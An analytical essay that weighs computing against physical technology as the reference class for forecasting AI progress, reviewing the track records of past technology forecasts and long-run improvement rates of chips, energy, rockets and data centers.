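# Choosing between computing and physical technology as the reference class for AI progress

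## What is a reference class, and why does AI fit two of them?

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case that their outcomes can help predict it. People who estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some advanced level can choose from at least two. One is computing, where chips and data storage have become cheaper and better at a fast, fairly steady pace for decades, and long-range forecasts have often held up. Another is physical technology, such as reactors, aircraft, rockets and large construction works, where progress has mostly been slow and forecasters have often promised too much.

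Advanced AI fits both computing and physical technology. It is software, but it runs on chips housed in very large buildings that need power stations. Much of the work people hope it will do, such as driving or building houses, is also physical. A forecaster who sees AI as the next step in computing will tend to expect it sooner than one who sees it as a giant engineering project. Their disagreement is partly about AI and partly about how to forecast from the past, so it helps to start with the method.

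### Forecasting from similar cases

The idea comes from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of information forecasters may have. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels sell. People rely on singular information even when they have little of it. When planning a building, they think through the steps, each of which will probably go well, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many possible problems (a strike, a late delivery, bad weather) will delay it. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy. Their remedy was to ask how long such projects usually take.

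*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed that it needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

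Kahneman and Tversky's procedure has five steps. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the distribution of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and then pulls the estimate toward the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if the forecaster's impressions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and an expert expects one manuscript to sell 12,000. The expert would pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which they convert into a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

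In the formula, the class average has a weight of 1 − ρ, so the choice of class hardly matters if a forecaster's knowledge of the particular case has proved reliable. But nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of advanced AI, so forecasts of it depend almost entirely on the class, which is why the choice is worth arguing about.

Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the idea into a procedure for public works. The planner chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. The planner then establishes the distribution of the past projects' outcomes and places the new project in it. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes a further adjustment for the specific project. Flyvbjerg would allow managers a more favorable figure only if they had evidence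 that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did.

The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Using data from 172 completed road projects, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi calculated that planners would need to add 15% to the estimated cost for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 32% for an 80% chance. Rail projects had overrun by more, so their figures were 40% and 57%.

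The British scheme grouped guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with rail. For the same 80% chance of staying within budget, a £100 million project needed £132 million if it was classed with roads and £157 million if it was classed with rail. Different figures may well be right for the two kinds of bus, and the government did base its categories on statistical tests of cost overruns. No one can run such a test on advanced AI, because there are no completed cases.

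Kahneman and Tversky wrote that an expert will, more often than not, think of several possible classes. A new book belongs with others by its author, others on its topic, and hardcover novels in general, and each group may have a different average. Wide classes offer more data but poorer comparisons. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), choosing well takes "both art and science".

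Kahneman and Tversky themselves raised the objection that a forecaster who always leans toward the average will almost never foresee an exceptional outcome. They accepted this limitation because anyone who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly flag many ordinary ones. Flyvbjerg also conceded that the method can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that suitable classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. Both concessions plainly apply to AI. They are reasons to hold any class-based forecast of it loosely, but I don't think they justify ignoring history.

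### Two families of technology

The computing-like class covers technologies such as chips, storage and software, whose performance per dollar has risen quickly and steadily for decades. The physical-technology class covers reactors, aircraft, rockets and large construction, which mainly move matter or energy and have mostly improved slowly. The best long-run comparison comes from Koh and Magee's *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), which uses records reaching back a century or more. Calculations per second per dollar rose by 30.9% a year and data storage per dollar by 26.2%, while engine power per dollar rose by 6.4% and battery energy storage per dollar by 3.1%. At those rates, computing power per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, and engine power per dollar about every eleven.

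This yearly figure is an improvement rate, the k in Q(t) = Q(0)e^(kt), where Q is performance per unit of cost, size or some other constraint. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested 62 technologies and found that computers and beer follow curves of roughly the same shape, though beer's is much flatter. So the two classes differ in degree, and some technologies don't fit neatly into either. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared two ways of making electricity that appeared at about the same time. American nuclear power became two or three times more expensive, while the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

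Researchers describe these curves with two rules. Moore's law was originally the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. In its general form, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles. If cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production, the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed the rule in 1936 after studying how a fixed design became cheaper to manufacture. Later researchers extended it to new designs.

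When cumulative production grows at a steady yearly rate g, the two rules coincide, with k = w × g. A technology can therefore have a high learning rate but a low improvement rate if production grows slowly, as with rockets. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) finds that the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from $87,023 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025. It gives rockets a learning rate of 21.2%, slightly better than the 20.2% it gives solar panels. Yet its fitted trend shows the cost falling by only 2.9% a year (the two endpoints alone imply closer to 5%). Rockets therefore resemble solar panels when progress is measured per doubling of production, but engines when it is measured per year. The yearly rate is the one that matters for predicting a date, but a forecaster who expects production to surge has reason to look at the learning rate as well.

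### What AI is made from

*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, divides the ingredients of deep learning into data, algorithms and computing power. Deep learning is the approach behind today's leading AI systems. Data and algorithms look most like computing. A better training method is text or code, which costs almost nothing to copy. Data on driving or handling objects is a partial exception, because collecting it often requires sending out machines.

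Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer uses ten times the compute, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises twentyfold, which is more than an order of magnitude (a factor of ten).

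AI chips fit the computing reference class. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the gain in their performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, well above Koh and Magee's long-run average. But better chips explain only about a quarter of the growth in compute. The compute behind the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which is 0.7 orders of magnitude, and chip performance per dollar accounts for about 0.17 of those 0.7. The rest comes from developers spending more to buy more chips and run them for longer. This split is rough because the two growth rates cover different periods.

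Those extra chips have to be housed in data centers, so AI also resembles construction. Epoch AI estimates that a data center that draws a gigawatt, roughly the demand of a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt. Smaller sites can be built much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the company xAI finished its Colossus site, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days. Many of these data centers are megaprojects, meaning construction or engineering projects that cost about a billion dollars or more. The factories that make the chips are megaprojects too.

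Data centers have nonetheless grown at a pace more familiar from computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But an improvement rate measures what each dollar buys, and a company can build a larger site by spending more, even if construction costs don't fall.

Electricity belongs in the physical-technology class because people have to build the power plants and lines. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of the country's average generation.

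The same underlying AI model could spread like software in one trade and like machinery in another. An office can download a program that drafts contracts and run it on computers it already owns, even if its lawyers take years to change their habits. A program that drives trucks needs trucks, sensors, maintenance crews and permission to use the road.

### Three kinds of forecast

The historical contrast between computing and physical technology also mixes different kinds of prediction. One kind, the trend forecast, projects the path of a measured quantity. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) expected the number of components on the most economical chip to double every year, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He had extrapolated from five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to 24 months, according to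 WikiChip.

An event forecast predicts whether something will exist by a given date. Kahneman and Tversky's example was the date of an effective cure for leukemia. An adoption forecast predicts how widely people will use something, and their example was the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. They regarded both problems as essentially unique, with little or no record of similar cases. Moore's article also contains looser predictions of this kind, such as home computers and automatic controls for cars, for which it gave no dates.

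Comparing Moore's projection with old promises of space travel means comparing a trend forecast with forecasts of events and adoption. Computing's better record may come partly from the kind of question its forecasters asked. Software projects also have a history of missing their targets. British transport guidance adds 15% to 32% to road budgets and lists 10% to 200% for IT systems, the widest range of any category in Flyvbjerg's account.

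An AI timeline is an event forecast, a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Much of the evidence behind timelines is trends, especially in compute. To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster has to assume how much effective compute the capability requires, and an error in that assumption can shift the date by years even if every chip trend holds. Predicting when most trucks will drive themselves also requires estimating how fast companies can build and buy those trucks.

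## Did forecasts of computing hold up better than forecasts of space, energy and transport?

Forecasts of computing probably held up better than forecasts of space, energy and transport, though by less than the famous examples suggest. People remember Moore's projection because it came true and forecasts of Moon colonies because they didn't, so neither is much of a guide to other forecasts. A fair test would take forecasts that the same people made about many fields at the same time and have someone else score them a few decades later.

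### A hundred forecasts from 1967

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener came close to setting up that test. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how those forecasts turned out.

According to Muehlhauser (2017), who studied long-range forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, eight judges independently marked each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, a 3 something that might still happen, a 4 a plain mistake, and a 5 "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average mark was 2 or lower. This is fairly strict, since a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 failed.

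About 45% of the forecasts were correct. Albright also sorted them into nine fields. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, compared with no more than 50% in each of the other eight: aerospace, defense, materials, lifestyle, the environment, human health, farming and biotechnology, and transportation and infrastructure.

The four best-rated forecasts were cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts straight to home receivers, and a range of uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and a cheap, reasonably effective missile defense. Energy isn't among the nine fields, so the study compares computing more directly with aerospace or transport than with energy.

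The size of the gap depends on how many of the 100 forecasts concerned computing. If a ninth did, about 11, then roughly nine of those came true, and the other 89 had a success rate of about 41%. If a quarter did, the success rate for the rest was only 33%. Computing is well ahead in both cases, but its 80% success rate is uncertain because it is based on so few forecasts. In a group of 11, judging two forecasts differently would change the rate by 18 percentage points.

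Kahn and Wiener expected to do far better than 45%. They wrote that "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" for each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. They were overconfident even on a charitable reading that Muehlhauser considers, in which they gave each forecast a chance of perhaps 65 to 90%. But Muehlhauser thinks they were more confident than that, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 imply probabilities of 17 to 83%. If they thought everything on the main list was likelier than that, they must have given each of its 100 forecasts a chance above 83%.

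Muehlhauser also points out that nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell how hard the forecasts were. Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts may have held up better partly because they were safer. Large companies already used computers in 1967, and predicting that this use would spread was much safer than predicting hibernation.

Albright offers a different explanation. By 1967 the technologies behind computers and communication had already shown sustained gains in capability and falls in cost. On this account, forecasts about computing did better because forecasters could rely on those measurable trends, which they couldn't do for hibernation. The form of the question can't explain much of the gap, because most of Kahn and Wiener's list consists of events and adoption, whatever the field. Even "pervasive business use of computers" is an adoption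 forecast rather than a numerical projection like Moore's.

The visible trends in computing in 1967 can't be the whole explanation, though. It also mattered that those trends continued. Airliners had been getting faster for decades by 1967, and a forecaster could have relied on that trend too, but today's airliners fly no faster than the jets of that time.

### Three science-fiction writers

The novelists Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein also wrote a lot of nonfiction about the future. Karnofsky, who co-led Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of their predictions to see whether people who think about the distant future get anything right. Arb Research, a research consultancy, collected about a third of the nonfiction and scored the predictions in it. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, describes the results as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky,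 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, gives the figures for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

Arb distinguished predictions of what technology would be able to do from predictions of how it would interact with the economy or culture. The percentages in the table below exclude predictions Arb found ambiguous, and the last column is the total minus the capability predictions.

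| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Its interaction with economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than what people would do with it. Together, they got 51% of their forecasts about capabilities right, and 35% of their forecasts about use. So if a forecast of what chips can do holds up better than a forecast of how many people will live in space, that could partly be because it answers an easier kind of question, and not only because chips differ from rockets.

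Karnofsky's examples broadly agree with Albright's results. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and passages from books on a phone screen. Clarke foresaw that communications satellites would let friends reach each other anywhere on Earth. But Asimov also wrongly predicted ground vehicles that hover a foot or two above the road, and Clarke wrongly predicted robot explorers all over Mars by 1983 and factories that use cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater. Karnofsky attributes much of Heinlein's poor score to outlandish claims about space travel.

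Two of Asimov's forecasts are exceptions. He correctly predicted that only uncrewed ships would have reached Mars by 2014, a restrained forecast in the middle of the space race. He also predicted an electronic device that didn't arrive, a transparent cube that would show ballet in three dimensions.

These scores also depend heavily on who marks the predictions. Arb first credited Heinlein with predicting that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, then decided to downgrade the prediction after a reader objected. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and mark the predictions in one of Asimov's newspaper articles. The model's marks matched Arb's on seven of the ten predictions that both had extracted.

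Graders disagree far more about Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold forecasts about computers. Admirers put his success rate at 86%, while a skeptic who graded the same list put it at 7%. Differences of ten points between fields or authors don't mean much when graders can be that far apart. Albright's gap between fields is at least 30 points, and the same eight judges marked every field, so differences between graders are less likely to explain it.

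### Does the method matter more than the field?

If computing forecasts did well because forecasters had trends to extend, then people who extended trends in other fields should have done well too. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) allows a rough check. Mullins, working for the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, searched 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, and found 761 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and were specific enough to assess. Researchers established what had happened in 435 cases, and Mullins analyzed 423 of these after dropping 12 outliers.

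A forecast counted as successful if the event came within 30% of the predicted waiting time. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 was right if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time under this rule. Forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 41% for trends without numbers, 38% for models, 30% for scenarios and 16% for expert opinion. Both kinds of trend forecast beat expert opinion by more than chance would explain, but the advantage of numerical trends over models could have been luck.

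In 2013, Fye and colleagues published an earlier study by the same company, covering 300 technology forecasts. According to Mullins, the company's earlier work also found that quantitative forecasts were the most accurate, and that forecasts more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones. In the 2018 study, extending the forecast horizon from ten years to more than twenty made no clear difference to accuracy.

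Some of the individual documents are more informative than the averages:

| Document | Method | Forecasts checked | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, *Outlook for Space* | Numerical trends | 28 | 68% |
| United Nations, urban and rural population | Numerical trends | 40 | 43% |
| NASA, *A Forecast of Space Technology* | Trends without numbers | 37 | 41% |
| Kahn and Wiener, *The Year 2000* | Scenarios | 32 | 38% |
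| Workshop on Alternative Energy Strategies | Scenarios | 15 | 33% |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization, *Agriculture: Toward 2000* | Numerical trends | 10 | 20% |
| RAND, long-range forecasting study | Almost all expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The best large set of forecasts in the study came from a space agency, NASA. Its numerical forecasts did much better than its forecasts without numbers on the same subject in the same decade, which suggests that method affects accuracy even within one field. Albright's results, which compare forecasts by the same authors across fields, suggest that field matters too.

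But the evidence that forecasting method affects accuracy is weaker than the averages suggest. Without NASA's *Outlook for Space*, numerical trends succeed about 37% of the time, no better than models. Nearly all the expert forecasts come from RAND's 1964 study, so the experts' poor score largely reflects that one study. NASA's numerical forecasts also needed more interpretation than most. The researchers rated 79% of them as needing "moderate interpretation", compared with 31% of Kahn and Wiener's. At least one forecast in *Outlook for Space* also concerned sensors, which are closer to electronics than to rockets.

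Mullins also compares forecasts by subject, but the categories are too broad to show whether computing forecasts held up better, because "technology" includes both computers and spacecraft. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and energy forecasts 31%, but there were only 32 energy forecasts, so the difference could easily be chance. The only subject that stood out statistically was the economy, at 18%.

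The study also found that errors in timing fell about equally on the early and late sides, which seems to contradict the idea that forecasters promise too much, too soon. The experts' errors leaned toward caution, since the events they predicted that did happen came on average six years before the date they gave.

Mullins could calculate a timing error only for events that had occurred, which was true of just 236 of the 423 forecasts. A forecast of human hibernation, for example, can't be counted as late because hibernation has no date of arrival. Leaving out such cases will make any group of forecasters look less optimistic than it was. *Futurism's Track Record*, an earlier essay by Muehlhauser that includes the failures, gives the impression that past futurists were often right about what would become feasible but too optimistic about when, and that they were poor at predicting which inventions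 would sell. Scientific American, looking back at Asimov's 1964 predictions, likewise concluded that almost every new technology takes longer than science-fiction writers imagine.

### Misses in computing and surprises in energy

The strongest evidence against trusting computing forecasts comes from AI itself. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No machine beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Later predictions about robots and self-driving cars also repeatedly proved too early.

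Moore's law held throughout those decades, so slow chip progress doesn't explain why Simon and Newell's forecasts failed. They had no way to tell how much computing power and what kind of program the task required, and they couldn't have worked that out from hardware trends. Their successors have much better data, including trends in what AI systems can do, but anyone who turns a trend in compute into an arrival date still has to make a similar guess about what the task requires.

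Early AI researchers' view of what was possible has held up better than the dates they predicted. *Futurism's Track Record* points out that in 1955 very few intellectuals apart from people such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann thought human-level AI would ever be feasible.

Kurzweil's forecasts went wrong in a different way. Karnofsky cites two assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Those about 2009 were true or nearly true about as often as they were false. Of those about 2019, 52% were flatly false, and false or mostly false predictions outnumbered true or mostly true ones by almost three to one. Kurzweil relied on exponential trends more than almost anyone, and some of his errors came from applying them to things that didn't improve the way chips did. In 2001 he expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. The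 gains at the time were a fraction of that, and they didn't rise sharply afterward.

A trend is useful for forecasting something only to the extent that the two are closely related. Knowing that computing power per dollar will rise tenfold helps very little in predicting lifespans, and it may not help much in predicting what software will do with the extra power.

Energy forecasters have erred in both directions. American nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s and the 1970s cost, on average, about three times what their builders had estimated. Underestimating cost is the familiar kind of mistake, and a forecaster can make it while correctly predicting that the plants will get built.

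Forecasts of solar power were at first too optimistic and later too pessimistic. In 1964 Asimov predicted that large solar power stations would be operating in deserts by 2014, but Scientific American found that they had been slow to arrive and were only then being built. Meanwhile, the International Energy Agency, whose outlooks governments use for planning, had begun to underestimate solar power's growth. It repeatedly projected that the world's annual additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. The price of panels had by then been falling for decades, and an analyst who simply extrapolated the trend would have made better forecasts than the agency, even though most people would class solar power as physical technology.

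Solar panels are a physical technology with a trend like those in computing, and a forecaster could do well by following that trend regardless of how the technology is classified. Early AI was a computing technology, but it had no usable trend in the thing that mattered. These cases suggest that having a durable trend to extrapolate matters more to a forecast than the field it belongs to. Computing's advantage is that it has had more of these trends than most fields, and they have lasted longer.

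### Two rockets from one company

SpaceX's two main rockets make an unusually clean comparison because the same company built them in the same years. Use of one grew faster than a well-informed skeptic foresaw, while the other arrived years later than promised.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about space travel, AI and self-driving cars at the start of 2018 and has marked them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits to having missed the growth of Falcon 9, SpaceX's partly reusable rocket. It flew 46 times in its first eight years, and eight years later the total was 582. The average rose from fewer than six launches a year in the first period to 67 in the second. Brooks calculates that the running total grew 38% a year and calls that very high for any complex technology. People associate growth that fast with computing,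 but this figure is based on the number of launches and doesn't measure how much a dollar buys.

Brooks doubted SpaceX's promises about its much larger rocket, now called Starship, but his own forecast was still too optimistic. SpaceX had said it would land cargo on Mars by 2022. Brooks doubled the wait and predicted 2026 at the earliest, which he now calls far too optimistic. SpaceX had also promised two customers a trip around the Moon in 2018. The billionaire who had paid a deposit for such a flight gave up in 2024. NASA, which chose a version of Starship to land its astronauts on the Moon, had a landing date of 2024 when it announced the details in 2019. By the beginning of 2026 the date was 2027, and Brooks didn't believe NASA would meet it.

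Starship first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its 14th flight, and released 26 working satellites. This followed what Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026) describes as a decade of development. The schedule kept slipping until the launch. According to Foust's *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (2026), SpaceX head Elon Musk said in early August that the flight would take place at the end of that month and that the launch tower would try to catch the returning upper stage. Later in August, Musk postponed the catch by "a few months", and the flight itself slipped by another month.

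Despite Falcon 9's success, few people travel to orbit. Brooks counts 28 in 2024 and 28 in 2025, up from 8 in 2020 but well below the busiest years of the Space Shuttle. Someone who had correctly predicted hundreds of cheap, routine launches might reasonably, but wrongly, have expected many more passengers. About half of the launches carried SpaceX's own cargo, much of it satellites for its internet service, Starlink.

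So within a single company, extending the curve would have predicted the number of flights by a proven design well, while forecasts of a new vehicle's first achievements did badly. The field can't explain the difference, because it is the same in both cases. AI forecasts also come in both kinds. "Developers will use several times more compute next year" resembles a forecast of Falcon 9 flights. "AI will do a scientist's whole job by 2030" is more like a date for Starship, unless somebody can show a trend that leads there.

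Even Falcon 9's launch growth was less secure than it looked in January. If the total for the whole Falcon family had kept growing by 38% a year, it would have reached about 740 by mid-September 2026. Spaceflight Now's *Live coverage* (2026) records the 700th launch on September 13. Foust notes that SpaceX had already ended Falcon 9's Starlink launches from Florida in August, as part of a move to Starship. Wall's *A vision of the future* (2026) reports that November 2026 was the first month in four years without a Falcon 9 Starlink launch.

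## How fast do technologies improve, and where do AI's inputs fall?

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster needs to know how fast the technology is improving and how far ahead the trend can be trusted. Several research groups have collected long records of price and performance to find out. By their measures, AI chips are among the fastest-improving technologies and most power equipment is among the slowest. Memory was also among the fastest until its price rose sharply in 2026.

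### The measurements

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) compiles performance records for 28 technologies. An exponential curve fitted all 28 well. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) gives their rates of improvement as 3.1% to 65% a year.

Compounding makes that range much wider than it sounds. Over ten years, an improvement rate of k = 0.03 multiplies performance by e^0.3, or about 1.35. A rate of k = 0.65 multiplies it by e^6.5, or about 665. Performance doubles every 23 years at the lower rate and about every 13 months at the higher one.

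A percentage rate of improvement can mean either k or simple yearly growth, and the difference is negligible for slow technologies but large for fast ones. A technology with k = 0.65 gets 92% better each year, which compounds to a 665-fold gain over ten years. If it got only 65% better each year, the gain would be about 150-fold.

Magee and colleagues also checked whether effort predicts progress better than time does, and found that it doesn't. The number of patents fit performance as well as time did for fewer than half of the 28 technologies, and performance kept growing exponentially even where patenting didn't. They concluded that Moore's law describes long-run progress across many designs better than Wright's law, which may suit a single design made in one factory.

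Nagy and colleagues, however, found the two laws about equally accurate in their 2013 study of 62 technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) got a similar result for 51 products. It explained that the two laws coincide when cumulative production grows at a steady rate, as it roughly had for most of the products. Its test also somewhat favored Wright's law by assuming that the forecaster already knew future production. Because the data contain so few sudden jumps in production, these studies can't settle whether a surge in chip-making would make chips improve faster.

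Performance records are scarce, and almost none exist for software, so Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) inferred improvement rates from patents in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. They used about 5.1 million American patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015, each classified under both an American and an international system. They treated the overlap between an American class and an international class as a technology if it contained at least 100 patents and more than chance would produce. This gave 1,757 technologies covering 97% of the patents.

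They then measured the centrality of each technology's patents, meaning how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. They used 30 technologies with known improvement rates to fit a formula that estimates a technology's rate from the average centrality of its patents, then applied it to all 1,757. In earlier work by members of the same group, a similar measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the known rates, which is strong but leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

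Most technologies improved slowly, more than 60% of them by less than 12.5% a year. The average was higher, at 19%, because a small number improved very fast. Only 201 improved faster than 36.5%, the rate Singh and colleagues use for integrated circuits. Mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment came last at 1.9%, just behind candles at 2.8%. Managing computer networks came first at 228.8%, and all of the 20 fastest involved software. One of them, software for controlling combustion engines, improved by 176%, while the engines themselves improved by 14%.

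The ranking is easier to believe than the highest figures. The fastest rate Magee and colleagues measured was 65%, so the triple-digit rates extrapolate a formula well beyond the data, in a field with few measurements to check it against. If 228.8% is a value of k, as the study's equation implies, network management gets nearly ten times better every year and more than eight billion times better in a decade, and it's hard to say what that would mean in practice.

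Farmer and Lafond started with the costs of 66 products, chosen mainly because data existed, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by more than chance would explain. Of the 53, 39 are chemicals or metals and only four are electronic hardware, and many of the records cover less than 20 years. Costs fell at a rate of 0.58 a year for hard disks, 0.50 for transistors and 0.45 for memory chips, compared with 0.12 or less for every chemical and metal. Only DNA sequencing, at 0.84, was faster than hard disks.

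### Coal, nuclear power and solar panels

Farmer and Lafond illustrate the spread with three sources of electricity. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and in the 2010s it was about the same as in 1890. The first commercial nuclear reactor opened in 1956, and electricity from American reactors then became two or three times more expensive. Solar panels were first put to practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell from $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013, which is the 2,330-fold fall mentioned earlier.

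A forecaster in 1960 who put both in a class called "new ways to make electricity" would have been badly wrong about at least one of them. The solar record is only partly like computing's. The 2,330-fold fall took 57 years, and at the transistor's rate it would have taken less than 16. Since 1980 the price of panels has fallen by about 10% a year, faster than for wind turbines but much slower than for chips.

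Coal also shows how one component that doesn't get cheaper can limit how far the total cost falls. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity. If the price of coal stays flat and plants get no more efficient, the electricity will still cost 40% as much as before even if the power station becomes free. Solar power has a milder form of this problem, because the other costs of an installation have fallen more slowly than the price of the panels. AI chips are in a similar position, since their buyers also have to pay for buildings, cooling and power.

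### How far ahead can anyone extend a trend?

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + n

μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative if the product is getting cheaper, and n is a random shock that differs every year. Earlier researchers usually drew a straight line through the logarithms and treated any departure from it as temporary, but in a random walk the effects of shocks last. If a product normally gets 10% cheaper each year and a shortage then pushes up its price, the price should drop back to the old line under the straight-line view, while under a random walk the best forecast is a fall of 10% a year from the new, higher price.

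Because shocks last, they pile up, and forecasts get worse with distance. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. With only five past changes to go on, the typical error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead. With 33 past changes it is about three and a half times.

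Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available by then. They made 6,391 forecasts, each based on five past changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simplest version of the model predicts. The model matched them once Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the following year. They chose the strength of this effect to fit the errors, so the match in overall size is partly built in, and the match across 20 different distances is better evidence for the model.

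Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias toward optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although few of the records are long enough to test this well. Forecasts improved when they used more historical data, which suggests that the trends were fairly stable. For solar panels, the chance of a higher price in 2030 than in 2013 was about 5% under the model.

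The test makes extrapolation look more accurate than it would have been in practice, because Farmer and Lafond had already removed 13 products whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known to leave nuclear power out. The random walk also isn't the only reasonable model. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 studies that extrapolated trends and notes that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

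Farmer and Lafond also found that products that improve faster have larger shocks. With their full model and all the available history, the typical ten-year error in price is a factor of about six for memory chips and two for solar panels. But memory improves so much faster that its error amounts to about four years of progress, compared with about seven for solar panels. A forecaster can therefore predict more precisely when memory will reach a given price than when solar panels will, which is an advantage of the computing-like class, at least for forecasts of prices.

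### AI's inputs on the same scale

The 49% yearly gain in AI chips' performance per dollar is equivalent to k = 0.40. Epoch AI calculated this gain by dividing the combined computing performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them. The plausible range is 36% to 66% a year. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips from Nvidia, the largest maker.

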